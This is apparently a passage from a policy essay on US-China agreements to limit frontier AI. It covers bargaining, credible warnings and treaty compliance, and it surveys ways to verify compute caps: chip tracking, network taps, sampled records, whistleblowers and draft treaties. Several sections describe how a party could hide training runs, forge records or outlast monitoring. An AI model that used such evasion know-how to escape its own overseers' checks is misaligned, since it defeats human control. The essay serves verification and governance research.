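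Fear of what a winner would do makes such suspicions more dangerous. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could credibly promise not to use a decisive AI advantage against its adversaries. The paper finds this hard if adversaries are confident that the United States would both gain the advantage and use it. It finds better prospects if they are unsure, because even partial reassurance might then keep them from starting a preventive war.

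### Lasting terms make for hard bargaining

In the yearly game, caring about the future always helps states keep an agreement. Fearon argues that it also makes it harder for them to choose one. There are usually several agreements that both states would prefer to none, and each state likes a different one best. If the terms will last, a state that cares about the future has more to gain by holding out for better ones.

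Fearon models the negotiation as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in. In his example, the better deal is worth 20% more to a state than the worse one, and both governments discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest outcome the model allows, they have about a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. By his formula, the average wait would be two years at a discount rate of 5% and ten years at 1%. This result assumes only two deals are possible. Fearon acknowledges that there is no clear theoretical answer when negotiators can offer compromises.

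A freeze on frontier AI at present capabilities would raise both difficulties because it would keep China in second place. Suppose the freeze gave the United States a payoff of 4 a year and China 2, instead of 3 each, with the other payoffs unchanged. The United States would keep its word if it gave next year a weight of at least 0.25, but China would need a weight of at least 0.75. If cheating had even a one-quarter chance of winning for good, China would cheat however patient it was. An equal deal would survive until that chance reached one-half. Preserving the American lead would therefore make a freeze easiest for American officials to accept, but it would also give China the most reason to break it.

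Fearon likewise finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, except when the disadvantaged state would suffer badly without a deal. China might accept a freeze that kept it in second place for a year to avoid a dangerous race. If the freeze lasted decades, its negotiators would have good reason to hold out for parity or for access to advanced chips.

The side that is ahead may also hold out. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon concludes that Dulles and President Dwight Eisenhower considered the arms race costly but expected Moscow to give in first. American officials who expect export controls to widen their lead in AI could reason the same way.

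In these negotiations, the side that would suffer more without an agreement tends to give in. A government that admits it is terrified of losing control of AI may therefore get worse terms, which gives it a reason to appear calmer than it is.

### Who believes a warning?

Someone who warns that AI is dangerous may be sincere, or may only want rivals to slow down. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that the Americans have found a real danger. If the Americans would issue the same warning whether or not they had found one, hearing it should leave the estimate at 20%. If they would always warn of a real danger, but would issue a false warning only half the time when they had found none, because doing so would harm them, the estimate should rise to one-third.

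Game theorists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that don't bind the sender or directly affect the sender's payoff. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that such messages can be informative when the speaker's and listener's interests are close enough, a result summarised in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026). A record of reliability can also make them credible. The United States and China both want to avoid losing control of AI, but each would also like the other to slow down. American warnings reach Beijing alongside tighter chip controls, so it is easy for Beijing to believe that the warnings are meant to slow China down.

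A speaker can gain credibility by giving something up, so Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. A rival could still dismiss the delay as too short to matter.

Proof of a danger removes doubt about whether a warning is sincere, but it can also reveal how far ahead the party giving the warning is. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos model had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and began helping defenders to fix them. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that can publish verified evidence of a danger. The warning allows others to protect themselves and makes a rival more worried about rushing. But advanced projects find such dangers more often, so the rival also learns that it may be falling behind.

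Suppose that 60% of the companies that find a danger are advanced, and that a rival speeds up only if it thinks a warning is at least 50% likely to have come from an advanced company. With one set of payoffs in Ding's formulas, advanced companies publish their evidence as a warning 20% of the time and the others 30%, because advanced companies have more to lose if the rival speeds up. Half of all warnings come from advanced companies, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings. If publishing became a fifth more rewarding, the publication rates would rise to 24% and 36%, but the rival would speed up after 60% of warnings.

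Silence would not necessarily be safer. In Ding's model, if a company publishes only to reduce the risk of a shared accident, its warnings lower that risk overall, even though some make the rival speed up. Large outside rewards for publishing can reverse this. Little direct evidence supports the model so far, and Ding accepts that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI says it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

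A warning may also persuade governments that AI is powerful but not that it is dangerous to its owner, which would give them more reason to cheat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that policymakers without concrete evidence will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They would then underestimate the risk of losing control of it, but they would also be less likely to start a war to stop a rival from building it.

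### Elections, ratification and the right to leave

A government may be willing to keep its word but doubt that its partner's next government will. Fearon treats such instability as another reason to discount the future. In the yearly game, suppose a country gives next year a weight of 0.8 but sees a 40% chance each year that a new government in the partner country will abandon the deal. The effective weight is then 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, which is just below the 0.5 needed for an equal deal, so the country does better by cheating first.

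In the United States, an agreement can also fail before it takes effect, because a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Chayes and Chayes (1993) recall in *On Compliance* that the United States sponsored the UN negotiations on the law of the sea, but after more than ten years of talks, a new American administration found the result unacceptable.

A US president can make a political agreement without the Senate's consent, but a successor can abandon it just as easily. President Barack Obama agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015, and President Donald Trump left the agreement in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt whether the United States would keep to an AI agreement after its next presidential election.

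Even a ratified treaty usually allows withdrawal. US-Soviet arms control treaties let either side withdraw at short notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its "supreme interests". The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002, after giving six months' notice. Such a withdrawal breaks no promise, but the other side still loses the treaty's protection. Many governments would refuse to sign without a withdrawal clause, though, because they could not respond lawfully to an unforeseen danger.

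A six-month notice period for withdrawal is about as long as the whole American lead in AI, by Scher and colleagues' estimate. A country could prepare its chips and staff during that period and start training on the day it ended. If its rival needed several months to restart, a legal withdrawal could produce the same lead as cheating.

### Do states usually keep their promises?

Chayes and Chayes think that fear of deliberate cheating is exaggerated. They admit that nobody can measure how often states comply with treaties in general, but think it reasonable to assume that states usually do. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests, officials find it easier to follow an established rule than to reweigh its costs and benefits each time, and governments feel some obligation to obey the law.

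When states do fail to comply with a treaty, Chayes and Chayes usually blame unclear wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that change takes. Four years after the Montreal Protocol, for example, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that needed help to collect the data. Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer rules, technical assistance and more openness, and they doubt that sanctions achieve much.

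They also argue that a treaty can survive some violations, much as a speed limit remains useful when most drivers exceed it slightly. They accept that the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia was widely seen as a deliberate breach of the ABM Treaty, which required such radars to be on the edge of the country. The radar stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States complained for years but never seriously considered leaving the treaty over it, and Moscow eventually agreed to remove the radar. The treaty survived that violation but ended when the United States lawfully withdrew, so a good record of compliance doesn't guarantee that an agreement will last.

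Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argue that states comply because most treaties require little more than those states would have done anyway. Their analogy is a school board member who hears no more mistakes at concerts after a 75% cut in rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestras now play easier music.

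Downs and colleagues therefore judge a treaty by how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. The 1979 SALT II agreement limited American and Soviet missile launchers but let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and the parties broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded its limit of 33,000 tons by about 3,000, and the Japanese cruiser Atago was 20% larger than Japan had announced. Neither poverty nor confusion explains such violations. In their model, deeper cuts make cheating more rewarding, so stronger penalties are needed to prevent it.

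Downs and colleagues have more trouble explaining the treaties at the end of the Cold War, which required deep arms cuts but had no provision for enforcement. They attribute these treaties to the collapse of the Soviet system. But the superpowers signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Rivals can sometimes make a demanding agreement without penalties when their political aims change.

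Chayes and Chayes's explanation better fits the AI agreements that governments have made so far. If Washington or Beijing fails to report an incident through the new channel, the likely reasons include an unclear definition of "incident" and a company's failure to tell its government. Clearer rules and better domestic reporting would help.

A cap on frontier training would fit the argument of Downs and colleagues much better. Both countries would have to give up something they are spending heavily to get, so their good record on modest agreements would be little evidence of whether they would keep this one. The speed-limit comparison also fails if a single violation could bring a permanent lead. Chayes and Chayes themselves expect states to demand stricter compliance when national security is at stake.

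Unclear rules would still cause trouble under a cap. In the 1980s the Reagan administration tested parts of a space-based missile defence under secret rules meant to keep each test within the ABM Treaty. Some tests complied only because of design limits that outsiders could not necessarily observe. An American company could likewise keep a training run within a cap for technical reasons that Chinese officials could not see. If they mistook the run for cheating, they might start racing in response.

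## How could each side check on the other?

Chinese officials would be less likely to make that mistake if they could inspect the training run, but an inspection thorough enough to reassure them might also teach them how to build the model. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between openness and secrecy is the main reason states seldom agree to limit weapons. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain it, because a state can remove that fear by allowing inspections, and states often refuse them even when they aren't cheating.

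### The price of openness

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that could build weapons in secret and one that wants to stop it. For an agreement to work, monitoring must be likely enough to expose cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to abandon the deal and exploit what it has learned. If no degree of openness meets both conditions, the arms race continues, although both states would be better off with an agreement.

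The first condition depends on how fast a secret programme could succeed. Let *λ* be the chance that it succeeds in any one month, and *τ* the chance that the other side detects it in a month when it doesn't. Let *G* be the cheat's gain from success, and *S* the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheat loses the reward if the other side detects the programme, and also if the programme succeeds, because everyone can then see the new weapons. If the programme itself costs little, the state keeps its word when

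(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G*.

Suppose success is worth six times the reward. If the programme has a 5% chance of succeeding each month, monitoring must have at least a 26% chance of detecting it each month to deter cheating. If the chance of success is 10%, the required chance of detection rises to 56%. At 20%, even certain detection would not be enough, because the programme might succeed before the other side could react. A rapid breakout in AI would resemble the 20% case.

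States can sometimes monitor each other well enough with spies and satellites, without inspectors. Between the world wars, governments limited battleships because their spies could reliably monitor construction. They failed to agree on wider limits. France wanted inspections to ensure Germany stayed weaker, but Britain feared inspectors would discover the weaknesses in its own forces. During the Cold War, too, most agreements covered only what each superpower could monitor from outside.

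Iraq is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use the information to help overthrow Saddam, not because it was hiding weapons. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, which contributed to the 2003 war.

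Other scholars consider domestic politics the greatest obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements mainly because governments refuse inspections strong enough to satisfy the hawks. Their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over two centuries, so the explanation matters even if it does not fit every failed negotiation.

### A secret that fits in a file

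AI makes the conflict between inspection and secrecy worse in some ways. An inspector could steal a model's weights or an improvement in training methods, which may be simple enough to remember. Letting inspectors only stand next to the machines is much safer, but it reveals little, because a server training a new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. A useful inspection has to examine the data on the servers, which is what the owner most wants to protect.

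AI's civilian uses also make checking harder. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and both the economy and the armed forces depend on it. AI fits this description well. An inspector looking for a forbidden training run might also learn about a bank's customers or an army's logistics.

Computers can also ease the conflict, because a program can examine a secret without showing it to anyone. In a technique called confidential computing, both sides first read and approve a testing program. The company then supplies its model and the inspectors supply their test questions, both encrypted. Security features in the chip allow only the approved program to use the data, and the program releases only a result such as "pass" or "fail". A digital signature confirms that the result came from the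 approved program.

Some information is also safer to share. A data centre's location is much less useful to a competitor than the models inside it, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that preparation could reduce the foreseeable difficulties of checking on AI to levels that nuclear inspectors have managed before. This would include developing secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and setting up a partial inspection system that governments could quickly extend. In China, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* likewise calls on scientists from both countries to work out independent checks that do not expose weights or trade secrets.

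### From a goal to a checkable claim

Nobody can measure whether a goal like "no dangerous AI" has been met, so negotiators have to replace it with something countable, such as "no training run above 10²⁵ operations". They then need to decide which chips count, whether work at several sites adds up to one run, and whether later training of the same model belongs to the total.

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice a training run might use 40% of that capacity. At that rate, one chip would need about 290,000 days to complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, and 10,000 chips would need 29 days. With 100,000 chips, the run would take less than three days, so inspectors who checked the records once a month might not discover a violation until it was complete.

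Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break such a limit down into claims that inspectors can check separately. They concentrate on computing that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. For the cap on training, the claims would be:

1. The country has declared every large collection of AI chips.
2. The declared chips did no large job that the country left out of its declaration.
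3. The jobs in the declaration are the ones the chips actually performed.
4. None of those jobs exceeded the limit.

If all four claims are true, no large violation has occurred. But a country that wants to cheat will lie about whichever claim is hardest to check. If inspectors had a 95% chance of exposing a lie about any one of three claims, but a 30% chance for the fourth, they would catch such a country only about 30% of the time. Declarations are therefore only a starting point. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also warns that developers' reports about themselves cannot replace outside checks.

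The first two claims are especially difficult to verify because they are negative. A country can show that a particular training run was legal by opening the run's records, but to show that it has no secret data centre, it might have to open everything to inspection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this unequal burden of proof among the main challenges.

Narrower promises can be easier to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of a claim that the model running on certain chips is the same one that passed agreed tests. Amodo builds verification tools and so benefits from demand for them, but the example is sound because inspectors need to examine only the declared chips. This check would not rule out a second, untested model running elsewhere.

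War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, considers a more demanding agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and carry them out only under monitoring. Advance notice would help both sides if neither expected a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, but if one side did expect that, notice of a rival's run might provoke it to act first.

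Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors could confirm all these claims and still miss the danger. A country that obeys a cap on computation might use better algorithms to produce a dangerous model.

### Counting and tracking chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much help they need from the country under inspection. Satellites and spies need little or no help, on-site visits need its permission, and some methods need special hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology.

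Counting chips in declared data centres needs almost no new technology, and inspectors could start as soon as they had permission. They would visit, compare the chips with the declaration, and install cameras to make sure that no chips were removed unnoticed.

A chip could also report its location by exchanging signals with servers at known places. The response time would set a maximum distance between the chip and each server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This would reveal the chip's general area but no trade secrets. However, each chip would need a secret digital key to prove its identity, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect such keys well enough.

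New chips are easier to track than old ones because very few companies can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines. Inspectors could track a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction.

The chips already in use are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

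Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only 15% of the chips, though Epoch did not look for smaller ones. Governments could require owners to declare where the rest are, and would have intelligence that outside researchers lack.

Satellites can spot very large data centres by their power and cooling equipment, but smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that, as better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of a verification system to fail. Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres.

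### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can compare the work in a company's records with the work its chips could have done. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs account for 285,000, the other 15,000, or 5%, could be idle time, measurement error or a secret project. Those 15,000 chip-days would provide about half the computation for a run of 10²⁴ operations. In a data centre ten times as large, a 5% gap would be enough for five such runs.

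Power meters and other sensors can help narrow the gap. An owner would need to explain why a chip reported as idle is drawing a lot of electricity, or why a job seems to take much longer than it should. But these measurements show only roughly what a chip is doing, and researchers have not yet made the analysis reliable against deliberate deception by a state.

Recording devices on the network cables, called network taps, provide more detail. They copy a random sample of the data that chips exchange, which inspectors compare with the declared job. Companies could add some versions to existing equipment, but the most thorough ones would require redesigning the hardware around the chips. Each side might also suspect the other of hiding something in the recording device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a cluster's traffic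 without a processor that both sides have to trust. This supplies raw evidence of what the chips did, but inspectors would still need other methods to judge whether the work was honest and legal.

Inspectors can also repeat part of a job. During training, a company saves copies of its model at intervals. Inspectors could pick one interval at random, start from the earlier copy, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result approximately matches the later copy. This requires a computer that both sides trust with the company's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest a guarded facility where the inspectors supply and secure the machines while the company controls what leaves the building. A match proves little if the company can invent records that pass the test, so inspectors would also need other ways to detect forged records.

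The most precise records would come from security features inside the AI chips. A chip could sign a certificate identifying the code and data that produced a model, and some proposed chips would also block forbidden work. But researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading manufacturers' chips, and some weaknesses cannot be repaired after manufacture. The inspected country also controls the building where the chips run.

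### Insiders and intelligence

A large project is difficult to hide from the people who work on it. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government would choose loyal staff for a secret project and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower.

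Whistleblower programmes are meant to raise those chances. The US financial regulator offers informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for informants and their families. Baker and colleagues also suggest regular private meetings between inspectors and staff, so that people with something to report don't attract attention by asking for a meeting.

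Inspectors would interview staff about a narrow list of subjects and look for contradictions. Evaluators embedded in a company, like those at Anthropic, could make this easier. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview people at the sites they visit. It also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member has used that power. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not established that they are reliable.

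Intelligence agencies can search without the other country's permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But an agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source. A third country would then have to take an American or Chinese accusation on trust.

Baker and colleagues call these methods layers because each, if fully developed, could separately check all four claims. The table lists each method's main strengths and weaknesses and its readiness as of 2025.

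| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Most precise record of the work | Chips may be insecure and hard to repair | Early versions exist, but not secure enough |
| Network taps | Can work with some existing chips | Best versions need new hardware | Research and trials needed |
| Power and other sensors, with repeated jobs | Can work with existing chips | Imprecise, and open to forged records | Research and trials needed |
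| Whistleblowers | Cheap and simple | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully | Could start soon |
| Intelligence | Needs no permission | Hard for others to confirm | Already in use |

### How many records to check

Inspectors could not repeat or read everything, so they would have to take samples. Suppose 1% of a company's computing records contain evidence of a violation. The chance that none of *n* randomly chosen records contains such evidence is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when *n* is 300. Checking 300 random records therefore gives about a 95% chance of finding evidence of a violation, whether the company has 100,000 records or 100 million.

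Inspectors need a larger sample to detect a rarer violation. If 1% of the records show it, they must check about 300, but if only 0.1% do, they must check about 3,000. If they recognised a suspicious record only half the time, they would need about 600 in the 1% case.

A large training run could be hidden in 1% of a data centre's work. With 100,000 chips, that is 365,000 chip-days a year, more than enough for a run of 10²⁵ operations. A tenth of that would be enough for a run of 10²⁴, so a stricter limit on training runs requires more checking even if nothing else changes.

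The calculation also assumes that the records are complete and that the company cannot predict which ones inspectors will choose. Random sampling cannot find a job that the company left out of its records, so inspectors also need to account for the chips' time.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a country has a 1% chance of cheating in any year, and inspectors have a test that detects 95% of cheating but gives a false alarm in 5% of honest years. In 10,000 years, the country would cheat in 100, and the test would detect it in 95 of them. It would also give 495 false alarms in the 9,900 honest years. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or about one in six, would reflect actual cheating.

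The table shows how this changes with a more accurate test, a second test or a less trustworthy country.

| Yearly chance of cheating | Test | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% detection, 5% false alarms | 16% |
| 1% | 95% detection, 1% false alarms | 49% |
| 1% | Two independent tests like the first, both giving an alarm | 78% |
| 10% | 95% detection, 5% false alarms | 68% |

Retaliating after a single alarm would therefore usually punish an honest country and might destroy an agreement that was working. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and ask the country to shut the chips down temporarily only if doubts remain. These steps would have to be quick, because a large data centre could finish a forbidden run within days.

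In this example, a clean result is much more informative than an alarm. If the first test finds nothing, the chance that the country cheated that year falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900. So regular tests could reduce suspicion even when they could not settle every accusation.

Using more detection methods catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. Six independent methods that each caught half of all violations would together catch 98%. But if each method also gave a false alarm in 5% of years without a violation, 26% of those years would have at least one false alarm. The methods may not be independent, since a government that can silence its staff may also be able to falsify its records.

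### Research that needs few chips

Some proposals would also ban research into better algorithms, which is much harder to check than a cap on large training runs. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study which found that developers had produced about half of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so a country could comply with the treaty's limit on chips and still have enough for such research.

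The other half needed more. Success in a small experiment also does not guarantee success in a large model, so researchers who want to know whether an idea works at the frontier eventually need many more chips, which makes them easier to detect. Inspectors could therefore examine the code for large training runs and look for methods that nobody had used before the ban. This would not stop secret research, but it would make the results harder to use in any data centre under inspection.

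Scher lists 28 possible measures and considers whistleblowers and intelligence the most promising against secret projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough to make interviews and outreach practical. For companies that have declared their work, Scher favours automated checks, in which an AI system reads code and reports only possible violations. Both sides would have to trust the system to work properly and resist manipulation.

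Scher also guesses informally that a legal ban would cut the effort put into such research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. A secret government programme would be the main exception, which is also what a rival would fear most.

AI that can do the research itself would weaken several of these checks. A project would need fewer human experts, leaving fewer people to interview and fewer possible whistleblowers. Copies of an AI researcher are easy to make and harder to find than people. But inspectors could monitor AI systems closely without violating anyone's privacy. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem, and one that gets harder once a project needs only chips.

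A government could use a ban on AI research as an excuse to watch scientists or suppress legitimate work. Scher sees little risk of this in whistleblower programmes, but warns that some other ways of monitoring people would need extremely careful design to prevent it.

### Building tools that both sides trust

A verification method that works in an American laboratory may be useless if Chinese officials suspect it contains a hidden way to spy on them. Joint development could reduce this suspicion. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped the two governments agree on how to verify limits on underground tests.

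Researchers from China and Western countries, including the United States, have begun similar work on paper. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe three complementary approaches. These are, roughly, checks by people ("oversight-based"), evidence that a computer can test ("proof-based"), and equipment built into chips and data centres ("infrastructure-based"). The researchers find that the methods vary in maturity and need more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. The paper commits neither government to anything, but it gives officials a shared vocabulary. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

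### How long it would take and what it would cost

Estimates of readiness differ partly because they use different standards of proof. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that on-site inspectors who could question staff and examine equipment would already make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for a known company in a cooperative country, but less convincing for a state that has hidden both the site and the staff.

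Lawfare reports that Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, have tested confidential computing for evaluating AI models. Lawfare considers the technology good enough to start with and ready for use at scale, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. Both judgements can be right, because a company trying to earn public trust is a much weaker adversary than a government trying to protect a secret weapons project.

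In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring device in under two years and then add it to existing chips. They expected most other technical methods to need years of research. *Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. These estimates leave out the time needed to negotiate access. If the American lead is 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, governments would need to start building the system well before they agreed on a limit, or rely at first on inspectors, insiders and spies.

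The cost of checking depends mostly on whether existing chips have to be replaced. Coe and Vaynman note that inspections usually cost very little compared with an arms race. But Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would cost about $600 billion. Adding monitoring devices would probably be much cheaper. If each device cost $500 to make and install, fitting one to every chip would cost about $10 billion. Fitting one to each rack of chips would cost less but provide less detailed information. These sums exclude inspectors, secure testing centres and research. Companies replace their chips every few years anyway, so governments could avoid much of the replacement cost by agreeing on security features before the next generation goes into production.

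## Which limits have been proposed, and when would they apply?

The proposals differ widely on when a limit would start, which affects how soon inspectors would have to be ready. Some would stop frontier training at once. Others would let it continue until tests or warning signs show that it has become too dangerous. The proposals also differ on what to measure, who decides and how the limit would end.

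### A halt that starts at once

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, is a detailed plan for a halt. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use.

| Training run | Rule |
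|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Forbidden |

The draft would forbid new models on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model in 2025 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could still use the 50 to 100 models that had passed the upper limit by mid-2025, but could not retrain them heavily. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that anyone could keep outside monitored facilities, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

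A developer who wanted to train a model in the middle band would first have to show inspectors the code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, so either country could stop it. A technical body could pause the run later if the model showed worrying behavior. The same body could also exempt safe activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the upper limit.

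The draft would control or forbid research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips and ways of spreading training across many sites. Research on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent because the act made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it.

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which would govern by consensus. The head of the technical body could change a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Countries would have 120 days to move their larger groups of chips to declared sites, and five days to answer an accusation of cheating. The draft permits sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence.

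The halt has no end date and could last for decades. Conditions for lifting it might include years of proven success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong protection against misuse. Either country could veto an early end, which reduces the risk of lifting the halt too soon. But a country that was behind could also use its veto to demand concessions.

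A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year, the Council and the technical body could act to ensure that the member did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and the member would have to cooperate. This addresses the danger that a country might prepare for a race during its notice period. But the requirement is demanding, because a superpower that had decided to leave would have to help dismantle its own capacity.

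Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for all this. MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate verifiable limits. The incident channel of September 2026 covers a small part of that second stage.

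### Limits that wait for evidence

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which development continues unless auditors find it too dangerous. AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, would set a compute threshold. They would examine every model above it periodically during development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and risk management. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

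The institutes are supposed to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable, but a pause is required only if they determine that it is unacceptable. Inconclusive tests would satisfy neither condition. Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Luca Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers of a danger, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps novices make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would make developers show that a model is safe, as other high-risk industries must, though they accept that nobody can yet prove this for AI. With today's weak tests, requiring proof of danger would let most models through, while requiring proof of safety might stop nearly all of them.

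Another difficulty is that institutes may be able to test only their own countries' models in depth, because such tests require secret information and security clearances. They would then have to accept each other's results, so the US government would depend on a Chinese institute's judgement of Chinese models, and vice versa.

A framework convention would put off most of these decisions. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, suggest that governments first agree on general aims and then negotiate protocols on particular subjects, beginning with public safety. The safety protocol would have four tiers:

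- AI with negligible risk to the world would need no common rules.
- AI with manageable risk would need a licence that met international standards.
- Only a joint international laboratory could develop AI with a higher but still tolerable risk.
- Nobody could develop AI with an unacceptable risk until better safeguards had reduced it.

A political council would decide how much risk to tolerate, and a scientific commission would estimate how much risk each kind of AI poses. If AI advanced slowly and safety research went well, few models would reach the upper tiers. If AI advanced quickly without reliable controls, even the joint laboratory would not train the most powerful models it could. By contrast, the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would apply its rules to an international laboratory too.

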